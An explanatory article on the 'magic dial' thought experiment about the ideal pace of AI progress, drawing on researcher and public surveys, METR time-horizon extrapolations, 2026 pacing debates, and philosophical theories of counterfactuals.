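# The magic dial thought experiment: should AI progress be faster, slower or unchanged?

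## The question and what it is for

The magic dial is a thought experiment about the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A person imagines a dial that sets this pace for the whole world and has no other direct effect. They choose whether to make AI improve faster than it otherwise would, make it improve more slowly, or leave the dial alone, and they give reasons for their choice.

Speed matters because many of people's hopes and fears about AI depend on when it arrives. Faster progress could bring new medical treatments to people who would otherwise die waiting for them. Slower progress could give researchers more time to learn how to control the systems they build, and governments more time to prepare for lost jobs or new weapons. Leaving the dial alone is also a choice, because it means accepting whatever speed companies, investors and governments happen to produce, and there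 is no special reason to think that speed is the right one.

### Why the dial is magic

The dial is magic in the sense that it has none of the drawbacks of a real policy. Turning it takes no money or effort. It works on every company and country at once, and it needs no enforcement because nobody can evade it.

Real methods of slowing AI progress are nothing like a dial. According to *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people have given a lot of attention to whether to slow AI down but not much to how. The post mentions taxes on tokens (the small units of text that AI models read and write), moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training. Any of these would cost somebody money and tempt somebody to cheat. The dial removes these problems, so the only question is what speed a person would want if they could have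 it.

A debate about a real policy illustrates how much the magic dial leaves out. Liron Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025) covers a proposal to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the abilities of the entire human species, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it. Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the ban. Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, argued against it. He said that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that people want, worried that a ban would give one officially approved group a monopoly on the research, and doubted that enough countries would cooperate.

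These objections don't apply to the dial, which needs no statute, approved group or treaty. But two of Ball's other points do apply, because they are about AI itself. He thought a ban would "stave off a lot of wonderful possibilities for the future", and turning the dial down would at least postpone them. He also argued that researchers can find out whether a very advanced system is safe only by building large parts of it, so a slowdown might delay the knowledge that people want the extra time to gain. Someone who finds these two points weak could consistently oppose every proposed ban and still turn the dial down.

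Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI company Google DeepMind, came close to giving that kind of answer at a World Economic Forum panel in Davos in January 2026. According to Stellar Moments, a website that summarises his public appearances, he said he would prefer "a slightly slower pace" so that society had time to adapt. He added that this would take international coordination, which the state of world politics makes extremely difficult. His preference answers the dial question. His remark about coordination concerns levers, which are real actions that change the pace of AI, such as a law, a treaty or a company's pause. He was neither calling for a slowdown nor excusing the lack of one, but listeners who confuse the preference with the remark about levers will think he was doing one or the other.

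### The basic ideas

The dial controls how fast AI capabilities (what AI systems are able to do) advance, but it doesn't directly control adoption, which is how far people and organisations use those systems. A model may be able to draft a sound contract on the day its training ends, but law firms may take years to rely on it.

How much a person expects the dial to matter depends partly on how they think AI progress is connected to its effects on the world. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disagreed about this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025). Narayanan predicted that the effect on the rest of the world would be gradual whatever happened inside AI companies, so on his view turning the dial would take a long time to affect most people's lives. Cotra worried that companies would use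 AI almost entirely to speed up further AI research, so that the effects outside would come late and all at once. In that case, turning the dial could determine whether governments have any time to respond. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, warned in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* (2023) that slowing the consequences of AI without slowing its underlying improvement could make matters worse.

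The baseline is the course that AI progress would take if nobody touched the dial. It is easy to confuse with today's speed, which is a serious mistake because progress may be about to accelerate. Suppose someone sets the dial so that AI capabilities worldwide advance at half the baseline rate for five years from January 2027. If progress in 2028 would otherwise have been three times as fast as in 2026, it would still be one and a half times as fast with the dial turned down. Ball had something like this in mind when he signed an open letter on slowing AI research in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) quotes a comment in which Ball described a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

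Every answer to the dial question rests on at least one counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something were different from how it is. The person choosing has to compare a future in which they turn the dial with one in which they don't. At most one of those futures will occur, and nobody will be able to check the other in 2032. This is a large part of why people who know the same facts about AI can go on disagreeing about its best speed.

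Expected value is a way of comparing choices whose results are uncertain. It is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a good future with advanced AI is worth 100 points, a catastrophe is worth 0, and the baseline has a 90% chance of leading to the good future. Leaving the dial alone is then worth 0.90 × 100 = 90 points. Suppose also that a slower setting raises the chance of the good future to 94%, but the delay reduces that future's value by 3 points. The slower setting is then worth 0.94 × 97, or about 91.2 points, which is slightly better than the baseline. If it raises the chance only to 92%, it is worth about 89.2 points, and the dial should stay where it is. Two people with the same values could therefore choose different settings because their probability estimates differ by two percentage points.

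A hypothetical is an imagined case used to isolate a single consideration. Physics teachers, for example, ask students to ignore air resistance so that the effect of gravity is easier to see. The dial leaves out cost, cheating and rivalry so that people can see what they think about the speed of AI progress. A hypothetical can go wrong if it leaves out what matters, and some critics think the dial does this by leaving out rivalry between companies and countries.

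### How people have put the question

The closest question to the dial in a large survey was asked in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports 2,778 responses from people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked participants which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and instructed them to "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." Like the dial's magic, this assumption removes the worry that a slowdown would hold back careful companies while reckless ones caught up.

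Respondents split almost evenly between slower progress (about 35%) and faster progress (about 38%). Of those who replied, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". In the same survey, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment above 10%. This group was larger than the group that wanted slower progress, so some people who saw that much risk must have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

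These figures need some care. Only 15% of the people contacted took part, and the surveyors found that small changes in wording had large effects on the answers to some of their other questions. "Current speed" also meant the speed of late 2023. Someone who wanted somewhat faster progress at that time may well think differently about the much faster progress of 2026.

Interviewers tend to ask about a button rather than a dial. For example, the chapter list for a podcast interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, carried by Black Country Radio, includes "Would You Press a Button to Stop AI Forever?" The question is dramatic, but it is a poor substitute for the dial because a button has no positions between on and off, and stopping AI forever is the most extreme slowdown possible. Someone who would never press the button might still want the next ten years of progress to take twenty.

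The conversation between Cotra and Narayanan is closer to a cross-examination. Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a controlled trial in 2025 found AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox, including how to order the DNA and get around identity checks. Would he support pausing AI development until defenders had fixed the weak points? Narayanan hoped that testing would give warning long before then, and he thought governments should control the materials instead, because he considered a pause "one of the least effective ways to mitigate this risk". Cotra then asked what should happen to AI development in the meantime if the world was unlucky and the result came without warning.

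This time he said he "could see some version of a pause being warranted", on two conditions. The evidence from the trial would have to be compelling, and a pause would have to change what attackers could get, so freely available models must not already be competitive with the best ones. His first reply had been about which policy works best. He gave his view on the pace of AI only when a second question ruled out the alternatives.

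Earlier in the same conversation, Narayanan had refused to engage with a different hypothetical, raised by Cotra, in which AI systems run companies by themselves. He accepted that businesses were heading towards heavy reliance on AI, but said it was "not even meaningfully possible" to discuss a world with entirely AI-run companies now. He compared it to asking someone in the 1760s, who could not have predicted electricity or computers, to plan for an industrial world. His objection would also apply to much of the dial question, because choosing a speed for AI progress requires comparing futures that may include such companies.

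Some critics do not expect AI to outperform humans across the board any time soon, and so dismiss questions about what would follow if it did. Mowshowitz says they should state that they reject the premise, "but also still answer the hypothetical". That is a fair demand on someone who thinks the premise is false, because people often reason from premises they do not believe. It is harder to meet for someone with Narayanan's objection. He may be willing to consider the hypothetical and still be unable to answer, because he thinks the necessary knowledge does not exist.

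### Why the question became practical in 2026

For years hardly anyone treated the speed of AI progress as a choice. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that even people who feared extinction from AI had tended to dismiss actively slowing it. By the summer of 2026 AI companies were discussing a slowdown themselves. Tim Fist and Saif Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, report that more than 1,300 employees from every US company at the frontier of AI signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading companies, posted messages in support, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The prospect that AI would soon do most of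 the work of AI research had changed the discussion. Progress might then accelerate beyond what developers could supervise, and the signatories wanted a way to slow it. Companies also began to slow or pause parts of their own work.

The debate produced the term "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Its supporters distinguish it from a pause. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. Fist and Khan want a narrower policy that would limit only the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks, and move the talent and computing power into safety work and into spreading existing AI more widely. A single dial cannot represent their plan, because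 it would slow one part of AI development while speeding up adoption.

The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow AI progress later if necessary, not an immediate slowdown. In the terms of the thought experiment, they were asking governments to help build a dial and leave the choice of setting until later. That choice will still depend on whether AI progress should be faster, slower or unchanged.

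### What an answer involves

Agreeing on what the dial does comes before arguing about risks and benefits. Otherwise, two people may argue for an hour before they find that one meant slowing research and the other meant slowing product releases.

1. Specify the dial: what speeds up or slows down, by how much, for how long, and for whom.
2. Predict what each setting would bring, compared with the baseline.
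3. Weigh the predicted gains and harms against each other, with their probabilities, and choose a setting.
4. Test that choice against the objections to the question itself, above all that nobody can know enough to answer it and that no such dial exists.
5. Work out what the answer implies for real levers, which cost money, leave some people out and may fail.

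## Deciding what the dial controls

Before choosing a setting, a person has to decide whether the dial controls capabilities or adoption, whether it covers all AI or only the frontier, and whether safety research slows too. They also have to decide whether it applies to the whole world or one country, how long the setting lasts, whether anyone can change it later, and who knows about it.

### What slows down

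Many complaints about the speed of AI are about how fast it is adopted. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, who fears for his job and can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. A dial that slows progress in capabilities would help him only if the trucks can't yet do the work. If they can, he needs a dial that slows adoption, because the trucks will spread as fast as freight companies buy them.

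Someone who fears that a future model will help a terrorist make a virus needs a dial that controls capabilities, because one harmful user is enough. The slow adoption of new software by most organisations would be little comfort. Cotra told Narayanan that regulation and people's preferences hold back helpful uses of AI in a way that they don't hold back harmful ones.

It makes more sense to count reliability as a capability than to treat it separately, as Narayanan does, because a model that hardly ever fails can do jobs that a model that often fails cannot. His research group has been working on ways to measure reliability. An agent that books the right flight nine times in ten makes a good demonstration, but a traveller who has to pay for the wrong bookings may not want it. If the dial ignored reliability, companies could spend several years making existing models dependable while the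 dial was set to slow, and daily life might still change a great deal.

A dial that held back only product releases would let companies keep improving AI internally, a possibility that worried Cotra. To slow capabilities, the dial has to cover the best models anyone has, whether or not they are released.

Whether the dial should cover weaker models too depends on what the person wants from it. Suppose it halves the speed of the leading developers but doesn't affect anyone else, and the nearest follower starts six months behind. After a year, the leaders have made six months' worth of progress and the follower has made twelve, so they are level. This limits the most dangerous system in the world, at least until the follower overtakes, but it makes things worse for a person who wants careful companies to stay ahead of careless ones. A dial that slows all AI equally keeps developers in the same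 order.

Safety research is the hardest part to specify because it overlaps with the work the dial is meant to slow. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers, defined it as research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", beyond any safety gained by making the systems more capable. This definition allows that ordinary capabilities research sometimes makes AI safer, so a dial that slowed capabilities research would also slow some safety work.

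Whether slowing AI progress helps safety research depends on whether the dial slows that research too. Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in four years, and researchers need six years to learn how to control it. At half speed, the capability arrives in eight years. If safety research continues at its usual pace, the researchers finish two years early. If it also slows by half, they do only four years' worth of work in those eight years, the same amount as without the dial. Parliaments and schools would still gain four years, but the safety research would be no further along when the capability arrived.

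In a middle position, the dial leaves safety researchers alone, but they have to work with weaker AI assistants than they would otherwise have. This best fits a dial that directly affects only capabilities. In the example, the researchers would then finish somewhat later than year six, and how much later would depend on how heavily they relied on AI.

### Where, for how long and with whose knowledge

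In real policy debates, the first objection to slowing down is usually that a rival won't slow down too. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he was concerned China would gain an advantage. That is a reason to refuse a dial that works only on the United States, but not a dial that works equally on every country. Someone might still refuse the worldwide dial, for example because they think the United States is ahead and a slower race would give China more time to steal its methods.

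Duration matters because small changes in speed add up. If AI would otherwise progress at a steady rate, a year at half speed delays it by six months, and five years at half speed delay it by two and a half years. Doubling the speed for five years brings AI forward by five years, twice the delay from halving it. A patient who hopes for an AI-designed drug might accept the six-month delay but not the longer one, and "slower" could mean either if no duration is given.

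The person should also say what happens when the dial returns to its unchanged position. AI might stay two and a half years behind, or it might catch up quickly because developers had kept collecting chips and ideas while they waited. In the second case, the dial would have delayed some progress and then sped it up.

A setting is easier to choose if it can be changed later. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a five-year slowdown would improve the world by 5 points and a 40% chance that it would make the world worse by 10. If the slowdown is locked in for all five years, its expected value is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, so they should refuse it. Now suppose they could tell after one year whether the slowdown was doing harm, and cancel it if it was. They would suffer only a fifth of the damage, so the expected value would be 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2, and they should turn the dial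 down even though their beliefs haven't changed.

Whether other people know the setting would affect what they do with the time. If a government knows that AI will advance slowly until 2032, it can plan new training schemes for workers and expect to finish them. Companies that know the date might time their largest chip purchases for the month the slowdown ends. If the dial is secret, everyone else sees only a run of disappointing models. Some would conclude that AI had reached its limits and stop preparing for anything better, which would waste much of the time the slowdown gained.

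### Half of what?

AI capability has no natural unit, so it is imprecise to say that AI will advance at half speed. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it with temperature. One more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, whereas one more point on a test of AI models may reflect a trivial improvement or an enormous one. A test can often show that one model is better than another, but it can't show that one improved half as much as the other, because equal steps in score don't necessarily mean equal gains in capability.

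One way around this is to measure progress in time. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, ran a small pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of AI progress becoming more than three times as fast. They explained a threefold speed-up as three past years' worth of progress every year. Similarly, half speed means that each year brings half the progress it would have brought at the baseline.

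Halving each year's progress is different from playing the baseline at half speed, like a film. Suppose the baseline would bring one unit of progress in 2027 and three in 2028, where a unit is one year of progress at 2026's pace. Halving each year's progress gives half a unit and then one and a half, so AI has advanced by two units at the end of 2028. At half speed, the events of 2027 take both years, so AI has advanced by only one unit. The two methods would give the same result if the baseline's pace were constant, but the more the baseline accelerates, the further AI progress at half speed falls behind progress under halving.

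The half-speed case uses the first method. From January 2027 until the end of 2031, the capabilities of all AI systems, released or not, advance everywhere at half the baseline rate for the same date. People can still adopt existing systems as they wish. Safety research also continues, but researchers have less capable AI to help them. Everyone knows the setting and its end date, and nobody can change it before then. In January 2032, the dial returns to unchanged.

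### One year in numbers

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, allows rough estimates for the half-speed case. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%.

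The name misleads people in two ways. An agent with a 27-hour horizon usually works for much less than 27 hours, because agents tend to be several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining short tasks also doesn't make a long one. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals the next fault.

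Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's report of November 2026, found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend continues, the horizon after m months is

27 × 2^(s × m / 3.6) hours,

where s is the speed of progress compared with the trend. After twelve months with the dial unchanged, s is 1 and the horizon has doubled about 3.3 times, to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. At half speed it doubles about 1.7 times and reaches 86 hours, which is just over two weeks. At double speed it doubles 6.7 times and reaches about 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person.

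These figures extrapolate the trend and are not METR's forecast. The danger of extrapolating is clearer over the full five years of the half-speed case, where the same formula gives task lengths of about 8,700 hours at half speed and 2.8 million hours with the dial unchanged. That is around four years of one person's work compared with well over a thousand, and it is hard to say what a single task lasting more than a thousand years would be. It is safer to describe the five-year result by date. If the baseline is steady, AI in January 2032 would be about as capable as it would otherwise have been in the middle of 2029.

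The starting horizon of 27 hours is also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human timings had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another. On that assumption, the starting horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. This matters less when comparing dial settings, because the starting figure cancels out of the ratio. After a year, the horizon at half speed is a little under a third of the horizon with the dial unchanged.

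Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises an objection that does not cancel out when the two speeds are compared. He compared projections of METR's time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the projections implied. If Naam is right, a year at half speed would sacrifice much less practical ability than the drop from 270 hours to 86 suggests, because full speed would have brought less growth.

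METR's results point to a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November tests included work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The formula describes tasks whose results a computer can check, and judgment may be advancing at a different speed. The half-speed case halves both speeds, whatever they are.

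### Three meanings of "held steady"

People who want neither faster nor slower progress often say they would hold AI steady. This could mean leaving the baseline unchanged, keeping AI improving at its present growth rate, or freezing capabilities at today's level. Only the first is the dial's "unchanged" setting.

The differences are large even after one year. The table applies the same formula to two baselines, one that follows METR's trend and one that is twice as fast. All figures are extrapolations from a 27-hour horizon.

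| Choice | Horizon after one year if the baseline follows the trend | Horizon after one year if the baseline is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze capabilities | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| Half speed | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| Keep the present growth rate | 270 hours | 270 hours |
| Leave the baseline alone | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Double speed | 2,700 hours | 280,000 hours |

If the baseline follows the trend, leaving the dial alone and keeping the present growth rate are the same choice. If the baseline is twice as fast, a person who asks for the present growth rate is asking for AI to advance at half speed, and may not realise that they favour a slowdown. Freezing is the most drastic choice in the table in both cases, though people could continue adopting existing models for years.

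There is good reason to doubt that the baseline is steady. METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days over its whole record, but every 130.8 days since 2023. The November figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is even shorter, although METR had changed its set of tasks by then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of capability it tested. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

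The trend could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January estimates, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, and could not keep increasing it so quickly once it made up a large share of their computing budgets. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

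The strongest sign of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up AI research at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the result means that the right-hand column of the table is not far-fetched.

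The estimate changed some forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that during 2027 a company will probably have AIs so good at research that it would rather lose all its human researchers than those AIs. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, so it differs slightly from a forecast of the baseline, which includes any laws, treaties and voluntary pauses that would happen if nobody touched the dial. Someone who expects governments to slow AI anyway has less reason to turn the dial down, because part of the slowdown they want is already in the baseline.

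### What the surveys asked

The AI Impacts survey of October 2023 defined its dial better than most by specifying the place, the duration and the treatment of rival developers, but its question was still ambiguous. It is unclear whether the "projects" that had to change speed together included safety projects. "Somewhat slower" could mean a tenth slower or half as fast. Respondents who chose the current speed may have wanted no intervention, or they may have wanted to keep the 2023 growth rate.

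Pollsters have asked the public a looser question, about the pace at which AI technology is developing in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted online and by telephone from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. According to Ortutay and Sanders, 64% said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% said "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

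The public seems far keener on a slowdown than the researchers were, since only about 35% of the researchers preferred slower progress. Some of this gap may be real, but the surveys took place three years apart, during which AI changed a great deal, and they asked different questions. The researchers chose a future speed for the whole world, while the public judged the present speed in one country. The public was not told to assume that rivals would slow down too, or reminded to separate new capabilities from the spread of existing ones. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast for the law to keep up may want laws to be passed faster rather than AI to slow down.

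Other answers in the AP-NORC poll give some reason to read "too fast" cautiously. About half of adults said that promoting technological innovation should be an extremely or very important part of the government's approach to AI. Since 64% said "too fast", at least about one adult in seven must hold both views. These people may want AI companies to invent different things, or the same things with more care. The poll can't distinguish them from those who would turn the dial down.

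Neither survey tested whether wording its question about pace differently would change the answers. The survey of AI researchers did test the wording of other questions, and some of the effects were very large. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated the same for every occupation. These are nearly the same achievement, yet the combined forecasts gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The surveyors weren't sure why. One possible reason they suggested was that some people thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

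The form of a question affected researchers' forecasts. Some received a probability and had to supply a number of years, while others received a number of years and had to supply a probability. For the milestone about tasks, the first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. But when the surveyors tried two definitions of AI safety research, one of which added an example about biased AI systems, they found no significant difference in how much priority respondents thought the research should have.

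The researchers also had trouble with a question that resembles the half-speed case. The surveyors asked them to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been over the previous decade if only half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort, had been available. Suspiciously many answered that there would have been no difference or no progress at all, and the surveyors thought some had misunderstood the question. A pollster who asked the public about "half speed" without explaining what would be halved could expect at least as much confusion.

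## Working out what each setting would lead to

Once the dial is specified, a person has to predict what would happen at each setting. People disagree about whether these predictions can be reliable, but some ways of making them are clearly mistaken, and theories of counterfactuals help identify those mistakes.

### What stays the same

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of an unstruck match to explain a problem that the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised in 1947. It seems true that the match would have lit if somebody had struck it. That assumes the room contained oxygen, the match was dry and there was little wind, and the list of such assumptions has no obvious end. Nor can a person assume that everything else stays as it was, because "everything else" includes the fact that the match did not light. Goodman suggested keeping only the facts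 that are "cotenable" with striking the match. But the obvious test of whether a fact is cotenable is whether it would still have been true if somebody had struck the match, which is circular because the test is another counterfactual.

The half-speed case, a five-year slowdown starting in January 2027, raises the same problem, because investors might not pay for as many data centres and governments might not pass the same laws. Two people who agree about how AI research works can make opposite predictions if one assumes investment would stay the same and the other doesn't.

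Adding a condition can also reverse the result of a counterfactual. The match would have lit if somebody had struck it, but not if the room had also lacked oxygen. Similarly, it can be true both that safety researchers would gain time if AI slowed down and that they would gain nothing if their funders also lost interest. The second claim is an objection to the first only if a slowdown would probably make the funders lose interest.

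### The nearest possible worlds

The philosopher David Lewis based his theory on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. On this theory, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in the worlds most like ours among those where A happens. Kit Fine, another philosopher, objected that if Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal fails is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so Lewis's theory seems to imply that there would have been no war.

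David Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied that some kinds of similarity matter much more than others. He assumed that the button works perfectly and that the laws of nature are deterministic, and then compared several worlds in which Nixon presses it:

- History matches ours exactly until shortly before the press, when a tiny miracle occurs, such as a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain. Events then follow the laws of nature, and the war begins.
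- No miracle occurs. Under deterministic laws, history must then differ from ours all the way back.
- One tiny miracle makes Nixon press the button and another stops the signal. There is no war, but his fingerprints are on the button and the click is on tape.
- An enormous miracle stops the signal and removes every trace of the press, so that history matches ours again for ever.

Lewis wanted the nearest world to be the one with one tiny miracle and a war, so he ranked the kinds of similarity to give that result. The most important is avoiding large, widespread miracles. The second is matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and the third is avoiding even small miracles. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing, "even in matters that concern us greatly".

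This last point applies to the dial. A person predicting the half-speed case can't assume that chip orders or share prices in 2030 would be about the same as without the slowdown, just because that keeps the imagined world familiar. Nor can they assume that something would cancel the slowdown's effects. They need to identify a cause that would do so after January 2027.

Lewis's ranking may also explain why people who hear about a slowdown start to imagine a treaty or a war. Suppose the question is only what would happen if AI advanced at half speed for five years. A dial would have to interfere with thousands of research projects for all of that time, which is a very large miracle. A few extra neurons firing in the heads of two presidents might produce a treaty that slowed AI just as much, so the treaty world is probably nearer to ours than the dial world. But the thought experiment specifies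 that the dial causes the slowdown, so a person who imagines a treaty is answering a different question.

Critics have found cases that Lewis's ranking handles badly. Suppose someone declines to bet on heads and the coin comes up heads. It seems right to tell them that they would have won, although the coin landed after the point where the history in which they bet diverges from the actual one. This case comes from Sidney Morgenbesser, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know why such cases come out differently. The example supports keeping events that the pace of AI wouldn't affect, such as an earthquake in 2029, the same at every setting of the dial. Elga makes a more basic criticism in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, arguing that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to make the past independent of the present.

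### Turning the dial as an intervention

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed a theory that doesn't rely on similarity. It starts from a model with variables and an equation for each one, which gives its value in terms of the others. In *Structural counterfactuals* (2013), Pearl works out what would have happened if a variable had been different by replacing that variable's equation with the new value and leaving every other equation unchanged. He presents this small change to the model as a replacement for Lewis's miracles.

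There are three steps:

1. Use what is known about the actual world to estimate the background conditions. For the half-speed case, these include how many chips each company owns and how far the followers are behind the leaders.
2. Change the variable. Here, this means halving the pace of AI progress from January 2027.
3. Work out the consequences using the equations that remain.

Pearl's simplest interventions fix a variable at one value, so it stops responding to its usual causes. Freezing AI at today's level would be one. At half speed, the pace still responds to money, talent and chips, and the dial halves the result. Either way, the dial changes the pace directly and everything else only through the pace.

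Intervening is different from observing. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) gives the example of a garden sprinkler that tends to run in dry seasons. Someone who sees that it is on can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on themselves can't infer either. In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) writes that people who ignored this difference when making decisions would avoid the doctor to lower the probability that they were seriously ill, and would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

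The same mistake can make a slowdown look harmful when it would help. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a major war. In a war, AI progress has a 90% chance of being slow, and the chance of a good future is 20% whatever the pace. In peacetime, AI progress has only a 10% chance of being slow, and the chance of a good future is 80% if it is slow and 75% if it isn't. If nobody touches the dial, the overall chance of a good future is about 70%.

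Someone in this situation who learns that AI progress has become slow should be alarmed. Half of the cases in which it becomes slow involve a war, so the chance of a good future falls to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 80% = 50%. But turning the dial to slow doesn't make a war more likely, so the chance of a good future is then 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80% = 74%, which is better than leaving the dial alone.

People who reason backward from a slowdown to its causes use the 50% figure when they need the 74% one. Lewis called this back-tracking, and illustrated it with two men who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he did ask, they must not have quarrelled, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that the second argument can be right in some conversations, but thought that people normally keep the past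 as it was. *Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett, 1984) allows more room for combining backward and forward reasoning. For example, if Adlai Stevenson had been president in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952.

The disagreement about Stevenson doesn't affect the thought experiment, because by definition the dial doesn't change the past. Someone who says that AI could only slow down if China and the United States trusted each other may be making a reasonable point about how to slow AI in practice. But if they also credit the slower setting with the benefits of that trust, such as fewer nuclear weapons, they are describing the effects of whatever produced the trust rather than the effects of the dial.

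Pearl's work also helps explain why choosing "slower" isn't enough without saying by how much. He imagines a diner who has had a terrible meal and wishes they had asked the taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Drivers take 80% of customers to the bad restaurant and 10% to each of the others, so the other two seem equally likely alternatives. But suppose that one driver in ten takes everybody to the third restaurant, and the rest use only the first two. A diner who ruled out the first would then have a 90% chance of going to the second. The percentages alone don't show where the diner would have gone. Similarly, "slower" could mean a pace 5% below the baseline or a complete halt, and nobody can predict its effects without knowing which.

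### Time for safety research

Halving the speed of AI progress would have several effects, and the effect on safety research is the easiest to work out. If the baseline is steady, AI takes twice as long to pass through each level of capability. Safety researchers therefore have the same succession of AI assistants as at the baseline, but each for twice as long. They do twice as much work before any given capability arrives, however much they rely on AI and even if their research requires an advanced system to study.

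This result assumes that the number of safety researchers and their annual funding stay the same, but a run of less impressive models might lead some funders to think the danger was exaggerated. The result also applies only to capabilities that arrive before 2032, which would have arrived by the middle of 2029 at the baseline pace. Capabilities due after that would all be delayed by the same two and a half years, unless AI progress caught up once the slowdown ended.

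### The compute overhang

If developers kept buying chips during a slowdown, AI progress could jump once the slowdown ended. The unused computing capacity that builds up in the meantime is called a compute overhang. Progress that would have come in several small steps might then come in one large step, leaving people less chance to find and fix problems along the way.

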